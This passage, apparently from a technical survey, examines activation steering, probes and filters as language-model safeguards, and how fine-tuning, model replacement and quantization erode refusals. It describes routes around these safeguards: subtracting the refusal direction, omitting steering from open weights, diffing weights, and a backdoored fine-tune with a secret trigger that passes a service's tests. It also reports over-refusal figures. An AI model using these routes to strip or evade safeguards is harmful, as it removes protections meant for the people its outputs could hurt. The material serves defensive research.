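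The team trained the score on 320 harmful behaviours and tested it on 80 others, using the same nine kinds of attack for training and testing. They also ran an adaptive attack, which was not used in training and searches for prompts that work against the defended model. The table gives attack success rates. The third column shows simple steering with a fixed direction, and the fourth shows circuit breakers, the trained-in safeguard that disrupts activations linked to harmful answers.

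| Model | No added defence | Fixed direction | Circuit breakers | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no added defence | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 19.0% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 51.3% | 30.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 19.1% | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

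The near-zero results come from the kinds of attack used to train the score, so the adaptive attack is a better guide to what a determined user could do. BarrierSteer was very effective against that attack on Llama but much less effective on Gemma, where results also varied widely between training runs.

Stronger steering stopped more adaptive attacks but made the model less useful. On Qwen, raising the steering strength $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. However, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that Qwen refused rose from 29% to 77%, and its general-knowledge score fell from 56% to 38%. Its school mathematics score had already dropped from 25% to 13% at the lowest strength tested. Three other steering methods caused about the same drop, so how BarrierSteer chooses its change to the activations is probably not the cause.

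Tran and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about how activations move, the correction pushes them towards the region scored as safe. The proof does not cover whether the text is scored correctly. An attacker who finds a harmful answer with a positive score triggers no correction.

### Probes in production

A probe only performs the check, and the software around it does any blocking. Google DeepMind's researchers built probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this research informed the probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

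A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores, so it can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If 100 tokens score +10 and 900,000 score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. Using the highest single score would catch the passage, but a long harmless prompt is also more likely to contain a high score by chance. One probe that used this method caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team selected a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

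| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks missed when rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads the text. It did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on long attacks and known jailbreaks, but it missed twice as many attacks as Flash did when another model had rewritten them as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

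Combining the probe with Flash gave the best results. The probe decides the clear cases, and Flash reads those with scores between two thresholds, about 8% of the total. One combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty overlap. The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a low error does not necessarily mean that few attacks get through.

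Anthropic also uses a probe to screen traffic, but its second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. Over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than Anthropic's first classifiers. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to break it and found one high-risk vulnerability. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, here meaning one that consistently extracts highly detailed answers to all the test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

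Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text filters because an attacker can disguise a model's output more easily than its internal activity. Google's results with story prompts cast some doubt on this. But the two systems are not directly comparable, because Google's probes read only the request, while Anthropic's system also examines the answer. Anthropic's testers also attacked the whole system, so their results do not show how much of the protection comes from the probes.

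### How steering for another purpose weakens refusals

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making them produce JSON, a text format that other software can read. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether such steering affects refusals. They derived one steering direction from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. They derived a second from 400 prompts that involved JSON. They then sent 400 harmful requests to three steered models. The simulated attackers could write prompts but could not control the steering.

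Both steering directions worked as intended but made the models less safe. Steering Llama-3-8B towards compliance cut its refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% but raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 2% to 38.5%. JSON steering increased Llama-2-7B's rate of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but it also increased the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 0% to 11.5%. Under an automated jailbreak, Llama-2-7B fulfilled 77% of harmful requests without steering, 89% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering.

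The two-number example shows how this can happen. A harmful request at (5, 2) adds up to 7, so the model refuses it. Suppose the direction for JSON is (−3, 1). Adding it moves the request to (2, 3), which adds up to 5, and the model answers. More generally, if refusal depends on a weighted sum of the activations with weights $w$, steering changes that sum by

$$\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

The change is zero only if the steering direction is perpendicular to $w$, and the usual way of calculating a direction doesn't ensure that.

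Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's word probabilities mainly in the first few tokens, where a model normally begins either a refusal or an answer. A model steered into opening a JSON structure skips the usual "Sorry, I can't" and tends to continue the output it has started.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between steering directions and refusal. They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and tested them on 100 harmful requests with and without two simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, steering the 14-billion-weight Qwen model towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42%, and adding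 a simple jailbreak brought it to 80%. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems generally made models harder to jailbreak.

A trait's direction was therefore a better guide to its effect on safety than its name was. In the five larger models, the more a steering direction pointed along the refusal direction, the more it reduced the success of one of the jailbreaks, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship (0.15). Directions that strengthened refusal also made models refuse more harmless requests.

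Removing the overlap before steering only partly solves the problem. In the example, taking out the part of (−3, 1) that affects the total leaves (−2, 2), which moves the harmful request to (3, 4). The total stays at 7, so the model still refuses. In the real models, however, this repair reduced the average effect on attack success by only 11% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction and that later layers may recreate part of what the repair removed. Measuring the overlap can still help a developer spot risky directions.

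Xiong and colleagues had some early success with another repair, including harmful prompts in the data used to calculate the steering direction. They recommend treating the direction like a software patch and attacking the steered model before release and again whenever the direction, layer or strength changes.

### Fewer needless refusals, weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Some developers may want to change what a model refuses, because safety-trained models also reject harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried to reduce these needless refusals with five steering methods on four models of up to 8 billion weights. To keep the models refusing harmful requests, they included such requests, paired with proper refusals, among the examples. They tested 100 harmful requests as plain text and with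 each of 25 jailbreaks, which made 2,500 attacks. The table shows the results before and after steering with a difference of averages.

| Model | Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests answered | Safe responses to plain harmful requests | Safe responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
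| Gemma-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have seen at most a modest drop in safety. But resistance to jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. One of the five methods removes the steering direction's overlap with genuine refusal, yet Llama-8B's resistance still fell by 25 points under that method.

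In Qwen-7B, the activations for harmful requests with a jailbreak were much closer to those for harmless requests than the activations for plain harmful requests were. A steering direction that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests may therefore also make it more willing to answer jailbroken ones. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning the steering on known jailbreaks may not help against new ones.

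### One strength for every situation

Researchers can pick the best steering strength for each experiment, but a company serving a model usually has to settle on one. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose a strength for each method on separate data and kept it fixed. Their benchmark has three gates, which test whether steering reliably produces the intended behaviour on ordinary prompts, whether the model keeps its general abilities, and whether the effect survives changes to the prompt. These changes include role-play, a different template and Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

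For refusal, the final comparison covered two steering methods on four models with 7 to 13 billion weights. All eight combinations failed the first gate, four passed the second and one passed the third. The first gate is strict because it requires a high score, a clear improvement and stable results. One method failed it despite raising Gemma-7B's accuracy on the refusal task from 32% to 74%.

The single pass at the third gate is less impressive than it looks, because the passing combination started from a lower score. The test uses multiple-choice questions and measures the average probability that a model gives to the option showing the intended behaviour. The passing combination, on Gemma-7B, scored 0.58 on ordinary prompts and 0.48 in Base64, so it kept 83% of its score. The same method on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.77 to 0.51, nearly the same final level, but failed because it kept only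 66%.

Base64 caused by far the largest losses, but these may be weak evidence about steering, because a small model that cannot decode a question has to guess the answer whether or not it is steered. Role-play and changed templates shifted the refusal scores by −0.05 to +0.13. Choosing an option on a multiple-choice test also differs from refusing a request. FaithSteer-BENCH gives good reason to test steering at one fixed strength, but the two jailbreak studies are stronger evidence of what happens when an attacker talks to a steered model.

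### How post-training affects steering

Whether a model tolerates steering depends partly on how its developer trained it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three raw models to refuse harmful requests. In the first, the models imitated example answers, and the second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third, a form of preference training called ORPO, teaches a model to favour good answers over bad ones. The team then added a refusal direction to the activations and tested the models on jailbreaks and 200 general-knowledge questions.

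Llama-3.1-8B could hardly be steered without damage. The table shows how many of the knowledge questions it answered correctly at each strength.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

A score of zero is far below what guessing would earn, so the model no longer gave usable answers. The version trained with reasoning lasted longest, but all three collapsed. Gemma-2-9B's scores stayed within a few points of the originals under every training method, even at strengths up to 20. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety and general ability share more activations in Llama than in Gemma. Activations also differ in size between models, so the same $\alpha$ can disturb one model much more than another, which could explain part of the contrast.

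The training method had a clearer effect on how much safety the steering added. On Gemma, steering the layers where the refusal direction was strongest cut jailbreak success by 18.8 percentage points after training with reasoning, but by 8 points after plain imitation. Steering the layers with the greatest measured influence on the refusal itself cut it by less, 5.8 and 4.6 points respectively. On Qwen3-8B, steering the first group of layers again added more safety after plain imitation (28.2 points compared with 10.8), but it ruined the model's general knowledge.

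Steering could also correct training that made a model refuse too much. After preference training, Gemma refused 31.2% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests. Steering it away from refusal reduced this to 20.4% with only a marginal increase in jailbreak success, a better trade-off than Goyal and Daumé found. This may be because the preference-trained Gemma started with unusually strong protection, fulfilling 3.4% of jailbreak requests compared with 44.2% after plain imitation. All three models had 8 to 9 billion weights, and the results may not hold for larger ones. Developers need to retest a steering strength and layer that work on one model before using them on another, even if both models learned to refuse from the same data.

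### Who can leave steering out

A steering direction is a short list of numbers that the serving software adds to the model's activations. BarrierSteer also needs a small scoring network, and a probe needs its own weights. All of these are separate from the model's weights, so whoever runs the model decides whether to load them.

While the developer runs the model, users and business customers cannot switch the steering off, and the developer can change the strength or replace the direction for everyone at once.

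Activation steering is an optional safeguard once a model's weights are public. The developer can publish a steering direction or a probe alongside the model, but each host has to install it, and someone running a private copy can ignore it. Leaving out a steering direction takes no effort or skill, unlike removing trained-in refusals.

A host can also lose steering by accident. If it moves the model to software that does not support steering, the model still loads and answers normally, and only a test with harmful requests would reveal the loss. Steering software also creates a risk of its own, because it can subtract the refusal direction as easily as add it.

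### Writing the change into the weights

A developer can make simple steering permanent. Many layers multiply their input $x$ by a table of weights $W$ and add a constant $c$. Replacing that constant with $c + \alpha v$ has the same effect as adding $\alpha v$ to the layer's output during every run:

$$Wx + (c + \alpha v) = (Wx + c) + \alpha v$$

Some models have no such constants, so the developer would have to add one to the design. Arditi and colleagues made the opposite change permanent by editing the weights to suppress the refusal direction.

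Conditional steering is harder to store this way, because no constant can reproduce a correction that depends on a score. The developer would have to ship the scoring network as an extra part of the model or train the model to imitate its steered behaviour. Circuit breakers are the closest tested equivalent, since they train a model to change its own activations on harmful text. In Tran and colleagues' tests on Ministral-8B, circuit breakers cut attack success to 30.2%, while BarrierSteer cut it to 0.8%. The two methods also differ in ways other than where they are stored, but the gap suggests that a developer should not expect a trained-in version to match the original.

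A permanent change is part of every copy of the model, so a host needs no special software and cannot leave the safeguard out by mistake. It also adds almost no computation. However, the developer cannot adjust its strength after release without publishing new weights. If the added direction makes the model refuse too many harmless requests, every user has that problem until they install the new weights.

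Removing the safeguard now requires editing the weights instead of leaving out a piece of software, but the edit may be easy. If the developer has published an earlier version without the change, comparing the two files reveals exactly what was added. Fine-tuning can also undo the change, as it does with other trained-in refusals. Raising the steering strength $\alpha$ offers little protection against someone who suppresses the refusal direction, because that method removes everything along the direction.

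## Safeguards when a model is fine-tuned or replaced

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a hosted chat model on its past loan decisions, and the developer replaces that model a year later. Neither intends to weaken a safeguard, but the bank's training changes the weights that produce refusals, and the replacement discards those weights. Both changes can also disrupt steering directions and probes, because developers derive them from the activations of one model. A text filter keeps running through both changes, although it may start making different mistakes.

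### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

About a year before testing TAR, Xiangyu Qi and another team studied this kind of accidental damage in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, then sent the model 330 harmful requests. After one pass through the data, the share of requests that drew the most harmful kind of answer had risen from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7B, trained with the officially recommended settings, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Another harmless dataset had a similar effect on both models. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected subjects.

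Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ran similar tests on the newer Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using as few as 100 Alpaca examples and only 25 training steps. They either trained all the weights or used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged.

| Model and method | Attack success before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | General knowledge at the same three points |
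|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% → 55.0% → 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% → 68.2% → 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% → 69.7% → 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% → 74.2% → 71.7% |

A bank would probably notice the damage to the fully trained Llama, whose knowledge score was close to random guessing. Qwen after 100 examples is more worrying because attacks on it succeeded almost nine times as often, yet it lost less than five points of general knowledge and so would have seemed fine in ordinary use.

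LoRA prevented the early collapse but gave less protection as the amount of data grew. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, though a smaller one than after training on harmful data.

More safety training beforehand did not make the refusals last. Guo's team trained Llama on another 256 or 10,000 examples of refusals, which cut attack success to 0% in both cases. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 85.7% for the model trained on 256 refusals and 59.6% for the one trained on 10,000. A 0% attack success rate before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

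Hossain and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning made open-weight models more harmful in their tests. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 for harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. These are worst cases across many training settings, so harmless fine-tuning would typically leave the model less harmful than 0.35 suggests.

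None of these measurements comes from a current leading model. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models lose their refusals as easily.

General safety tests can also miss the loss of safety that matters most to a customer. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a case much like the bank's, in which a developer fine-tuned a credit-risk model on 1,035 loan decisions. Refusals on general tests fell by only 4 percentage points. But the model refused none of the prompts that pressed it to break fair-lending rules, and 96% of its answers to them contained justifications based on protected characteristics such as sex or religion.

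### Why a few harmless examples are enough

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harm but breaks the link between recognising it and refusing. When Guo and colleagues copied the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned one at the start of an answer, they restored 96.9% of its lost preference for refusing. Making each answer begin with "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without further training. This helps diagnose the problem but isn't a practical fix, because answers to harmless questions would also begin with an apology. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models that process sound could likewise still detect harm after fine-tuning but refused less.

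*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several proposed reasons why the link is weak. Refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, and refusal depends on a small share of the weights. Pretraining used far more data than refusal training, so further training may quickly pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. These explanations are compatible with one another and with the effect of the added apology.

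The customer's data may also explain the loss of safety, because some harmless examples change the weights much as harmful ones would. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier research in which training on such examples weakened safety. It also studies examples that give helpful answers to harmless requests the model used to refuse. A business that wants fewer needless refusals might well collect examples of this kind.

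Resemblance to harmful data is only part of the cause. Guo's team selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights was least like that of harmful training. After Llama was fine-tuned on them, attack success still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the last layers. After fine-tuning, a measure of how strongly small weight changes affect refusals rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, while the same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. They measured this after the damage had occurred, so the figures are better evidence of where refusals fail than of what causes the failure.

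### What a fine-tuning service can do

Screening customers' training data does little against accidental damage, because the bank's data contain nothing harmful. It can stop some malicious customers, but in 2023 OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 plainly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when they asked it to judge the examples against the usage policies, so better screening was already possible.

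Mixing safety examples into the customer's data helped somewhat. Adding 250 to 1,000 of them to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%, still about four times the original 5.5%. Guo and colleagues had more success training on safety examples after the harmless data. Ten examples brought attack success back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. The models and training methods differed, so these results do not show which order is better. A model that refuses everything would also score 0%, so a service needs to check that the repaired model still answers harmless requests.

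Another option is to restrict what fine-tuning can change. *RefusalGuard* keeps the activation patterns behind refusals in place during training. It preserved much more safety than ordinary LoRA, with competitive results in mathematics. Offering customers activation steering instead of fine-tuning would not avoid the problem, because Xiong and colleagues found that steering a model towards JSON output also weakened its refusals.

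Testing the finished model is the most direct check, provided the tests cover the customer's field, but it is less reliable when the customer wants to deceive the service. Qi's team trained a model that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without a secret phrase and 63.3% of those with it. A service that didn't know the phrase would have approved the model. The service can still keep its own filters around the customer's version, however the training has changed the weights.

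When the developer replaces the underlying model, the bank's fine-tuning does not transfer, so the bank has to fine-tune the new model. Even before that fine-tuning, the new model's refusals may be stronger or weaker than the old one's. For example, refusals of cybersecurity jailbreaks improved greatly from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, while trained-in safety declined slightly from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. In either case, the new fine-tuning can weaken refusals again, so a good test result from the previous year no longer applies.

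### Probes after an update

If fine-tuning leaves a model's internal representation of harm intact, a probe might keep working after the model's refusals have failed. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on two chat models, with about 2 and 7 billion weights, by training probes on the original models and applying them unchanged to updated versions. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

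After LoRA fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests, and in 14% the probe became unusable, with an AUC below 0.70. Compression alone rarely did such damage. The results depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect:

| Target of the probe | Median AUC before | Tests with a large drop | Tests in which the probe became unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
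| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Requests a model should refuse | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

A third of the tests behind this table used compressed models, so the rates after fine-tuning alone are higher than those shown. On the other hand, the tests covered probes in six layers, including some that a developer would not choose. Two of the three fine-tuning datasets dealt with safety or privacy. Only the third, on following general instructions, resembled what an ordinary customer might use.

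The damage was usually reversible. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the information was still there but had moved. Duan also found a cheaper repair that needs no labelled examples. The developer runs both versions on the same texts and calculates a table of numbers $A$ that turns the new activations $h'$ back into approximations of the old ones. The old probe, with weights $w$ and constant $b$, then computes

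$$\text{score} = w\cdot(Ah') + b$$

All 111 damaged probes that Duan treated this way met the standard for repair, which was fairly lenient (regaining half the lost accuracy or reaching an AUC above 0.70). But the probes for harmful requests and personal information recovered almost completely. A hosted service holds both versions of the model, so it could run this repair for every customer.

Probes can survive much heavier training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which had not yet had any chat training. He then applied the probes unchanged to each model's chat version and to a reasoning version that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

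A probe's score depends only on movement along its weights $w$, so a turn into unrelated directions need not affect it. If a turn of angle $\theta$ were the only change and the scores formed simple bell curves, a probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, or 82% at 35 degrees. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved.

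The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a set of dangerous requests and harmless ones that use the same alarming words, and chose the best layer for each probe. Duan used XSTest for the probe in the last row of the table, and it was also stable. Duan trained the probe for harmful requests on other data, and it failed more often. A developer therefore can't assume that if one probe survives an update, another will too.

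A filter can make more errors after an update even if its AUC stays the same, because its decisions also depend on a threshold. Suppose two harmless requests score −3 and −1, two harmful ones score 1 and 3, and the system blocks everything above 0. If an update raises every score by 2, AUC remains perfect because the harmful requests still score higher than the harmless ones. But one harmless request now scores 1, so the system blocks it. Something similar may have happened in Tsatsos's tests. At their default threshold, his probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning versions.

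### Steering directions after an update

A steering direction is probably less portable than a probe. Nguyen and colleagues found that their three training methods produced different refusal directions, even in the same base model. In the later layers of Gemma-2-9B, the directions from imitation training and preference training were about 37 to 44 degrees apart. At 44 degrees, only 72% of the old direction's length points along the new one. The rest pushes the activations in another direction, with effects that are hard to predict. Adding written reasoning to the training changed the direction further. A developer that changes its training method between versions should therefore calculate a new direction, even if the model's design stays the same.

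*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measured how well steering directions transfer between versions of a model. Directions that improved mathematics in chat models gave the corresponding base models only 28% to 38% of the improvement that those base models got from their own directions. Directions for refusal may transfer better or worse.

### Why a new architecture forces a refit

If the replacement has a different architecture, the old direction may not fit. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers and Qwen2.5-14B with 5,120, so a direction from one is the wrong length to add to the other's activations. Matching lengths would not be enough, because each model develops its own internal representation during training, and the hundredth number in one has no particular connection with the hundredth number in another.

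Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried to translate between such codes. They ran three models from different families on the same 12,800 neutral texts and used the results to fit a map from the activations $h_A$ of one model to the activations $h_B$ of another:

$$h_B \approx Mh_A + c$$

A steering direction is a difference between two activations, so the constant $c$ cancels and the translated direction is $Mv$. Reusing the old probe requires a map from the new model's activations to the old model's representation, so that the probe can score them.

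The translated probes achieved 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of the new model's own probes. If the new model's own probe had an AUC of 0.97, for example, a translated one would reach about 0.88 to 0.93. Translated steering directions were less reliable, keeping 44% to 93% of the effect. These tests covered truthfulness and review sentiment, but not refusal or harmful requests.

Translating a probe to a new model saves the work of labelling new examples, but a developer that already has labelled examples can fit a new probe instead. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved from a smaller model to a larger one nearly matched the larger model's own probes after retraining. Developers also need to fit probes and steering directions separately. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the direction that best detected truthfulness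 had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of a direction calculated as a simple difference of averages.

### A text filter in front of a new model

Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests showed that a text filter reading only the prompt works the same whichever model is behind it, so it doesn't need to be refitted when the model changes.

After a model is replaced, an output filter has to classify text generated by a different model. The filter in the earlier example missed 16 of 100 harmful requests and blocked 225 of 9,900 harmless ones. Suppose it scores answers instead, with the same error rates on the old model's answers. If the new model describes dangerous steps in blander language, so that harmful answers score half a point lower, the filter misses 31 of the 100. If the new model's harmless answers are longer and more technical and score half a point higher, the filter blocks about 660 of the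 9,900.

In Tsatsos's study, the AUC of a simple text classifier fell from 0.73 on XSTest to 0.64 on prompts that other people had written by a different method. The test used prompts rather than answers from a new model, but it shows how much a classifier can depend on the style of its examples.

A filter trained on finished answers may raise a false alarm when the model discusses a harmful request in its written reasoning before refusing it. If the filter skips the reasoning, it will miss any dangerous detail there that the user can read. A model that uses tools can also put harmful content in a file or a command while sending the user a harmless message, so a filter that reads only the message will miss it.

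The size of these shifts depends on the filter and the model, so a developer has to measure it. A developer who copies a system prompt word for word to a new model also has to test it there, because the standard prompt that protected an altered Llama 2 did nothing for a Qwen model of the same size.

### Checks after each change

A proper check requires both the developer, which has access to the activations and filters, and the bank, which knows which answers would break lending rules.

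| Safeguard | After the bank's fine-tuning | After the developer replaces the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | Compare refusals before and after, using plain requests, jailbreaks and requests from the bank's field | Test the new model, then test it again once the bank has fine-tuned it |
| Steering direction | Retest harmful and harmless requests at the current strength | Calculate a new direction, choose the layer and strength again, then test |
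| Probe | Measure misses and false alarms at the threshold in use; realign or retrain if they have risen | Fit a new probe if the architecture has changed; otherwise test the old one and reset its threshold |
| Text filter | Check a sample of the fine-tuned model's answers for misses and false alarms | Do the same with the new model's answers, reasoning and tool commands |

Duan found that information available before an update, such as a probe's layer and original accuracy, helps predict which probes will fail. A service with many customers could use these predictions to decide which probes to check first, but it would still need to check the rest.

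The developer also needs to test the safeguards together. Suppose an input filter misses 5% of harmful requests, independently of whether the model refuses them. With the Llama model that Guo's team trained on 100 harmless examples, about 3 of 1,000 harmful requests would get past both the filter and the model's refusals before the training, and about 38 would afterwards. Testing the filter alone would not reveal this increase, because its miss rate would still be 5%.

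## What quantization does to refusals

People who run an open-weight model on a laptop or phone usually run a compressed copy, often made by someone other than the developer. The usual compression method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Although nobody trains the compressed model to behave differently, some copies have lost most of their refusals, while others refuse as often as the original or more often.

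### What the software rounds

Developers typically publish weights as 16-bit numbers. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values, which makes the file about a quarter as large. Suppose four weights are 0.23, −0.41, 0.68 and 0.04, and the 16 allowed values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. The software stores 0.2, −0.4, 0.7 and 0. If the model multiplies the weights by inputs of 3, 2, 1 and 4 and adds the results, it gets 0.71 with the original weights and 0.50 with the rounded ones. A model that refuses whenever this total exceeds 0.6 would answer after rounding. An 8-bit copy has 256 allowed values, so the steps are about 16 times smaller and the total would hardly change.

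The software sets a separate step size for each small group of weights, often 32 or 64 of them, because one large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the group in the example also contained a weight of 7, the steps would have to be about 1, and three of the four original weights would become 0.

Compression formats differ in how they pick the rounded values. GGUF is a family of file formats for programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama, with versions from roughly 8 bits per weight (Q8_0) down to a nominal 2 (Q2_K). AWQ and GPTQ, mostly used at 4 bits, run sample texts through the model before rounding. AWQ uses the activations to find the weights that matter most, while GPTQ estimates how rounding errors affect a layer's output and adjusts other weights to compensate.

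A host can also compress the key-value (KV) cache, which stores some of the model's activations for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. With long texts, this cache can take up most of the memory. Compressing it doesn't change the weights, so two hosts can run identical model files and still get different refusals.

### Nine copies that a quality check would have passed

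People who compress a model normally check that it still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a good result on that check justifies skipping safety tests. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, with 45 compressed versions of six models, plus a baseline for each model. The largest had about 7 billion weights.

In nine of the compressed versions, quality fell by less than 2 percentage points or even rose, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Three of the nine were copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta:

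| Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q3_K_S, about 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | +8.5 | −68.2 |

The quality score here is BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference text. Anyone choosing by this score would have picked the GPTQ copy, which had lost the most refusals. Rounding does not normally improve a model, so the eight-point rise probably means the answers changed in some way that happens to raise the score. The 3-bit copy kept far more refusals than the two 4-bit copies, so the number of bits was a poor guide to safety.

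The next table gives the results by format. A judge model scored the refusals in the last column, and its figures differ somewhat from those of the direct refusal measure used above.

| Format | Versions tested | Quality held but refusals fell | Rejected after safety tests | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
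| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

A tenth version, Mistral-7B in Q2_K, narrowly missed the quality limit. To check the judge, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers. The two sets of labels matched on 89.9% of them, and all ten cases still appeared under the second set. No people labelled the answers, so both judges could still have made the same mistakes.

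Compressed versions that lost refusals also tended to vary the wording of their remaining refusals more. Kadadekar turned this into a quick screening score, which flagged all ten cases and cleared 23 of the 45 versions. Because the score was fitted to the same 45 versions, it would need recalibration before use on other models.

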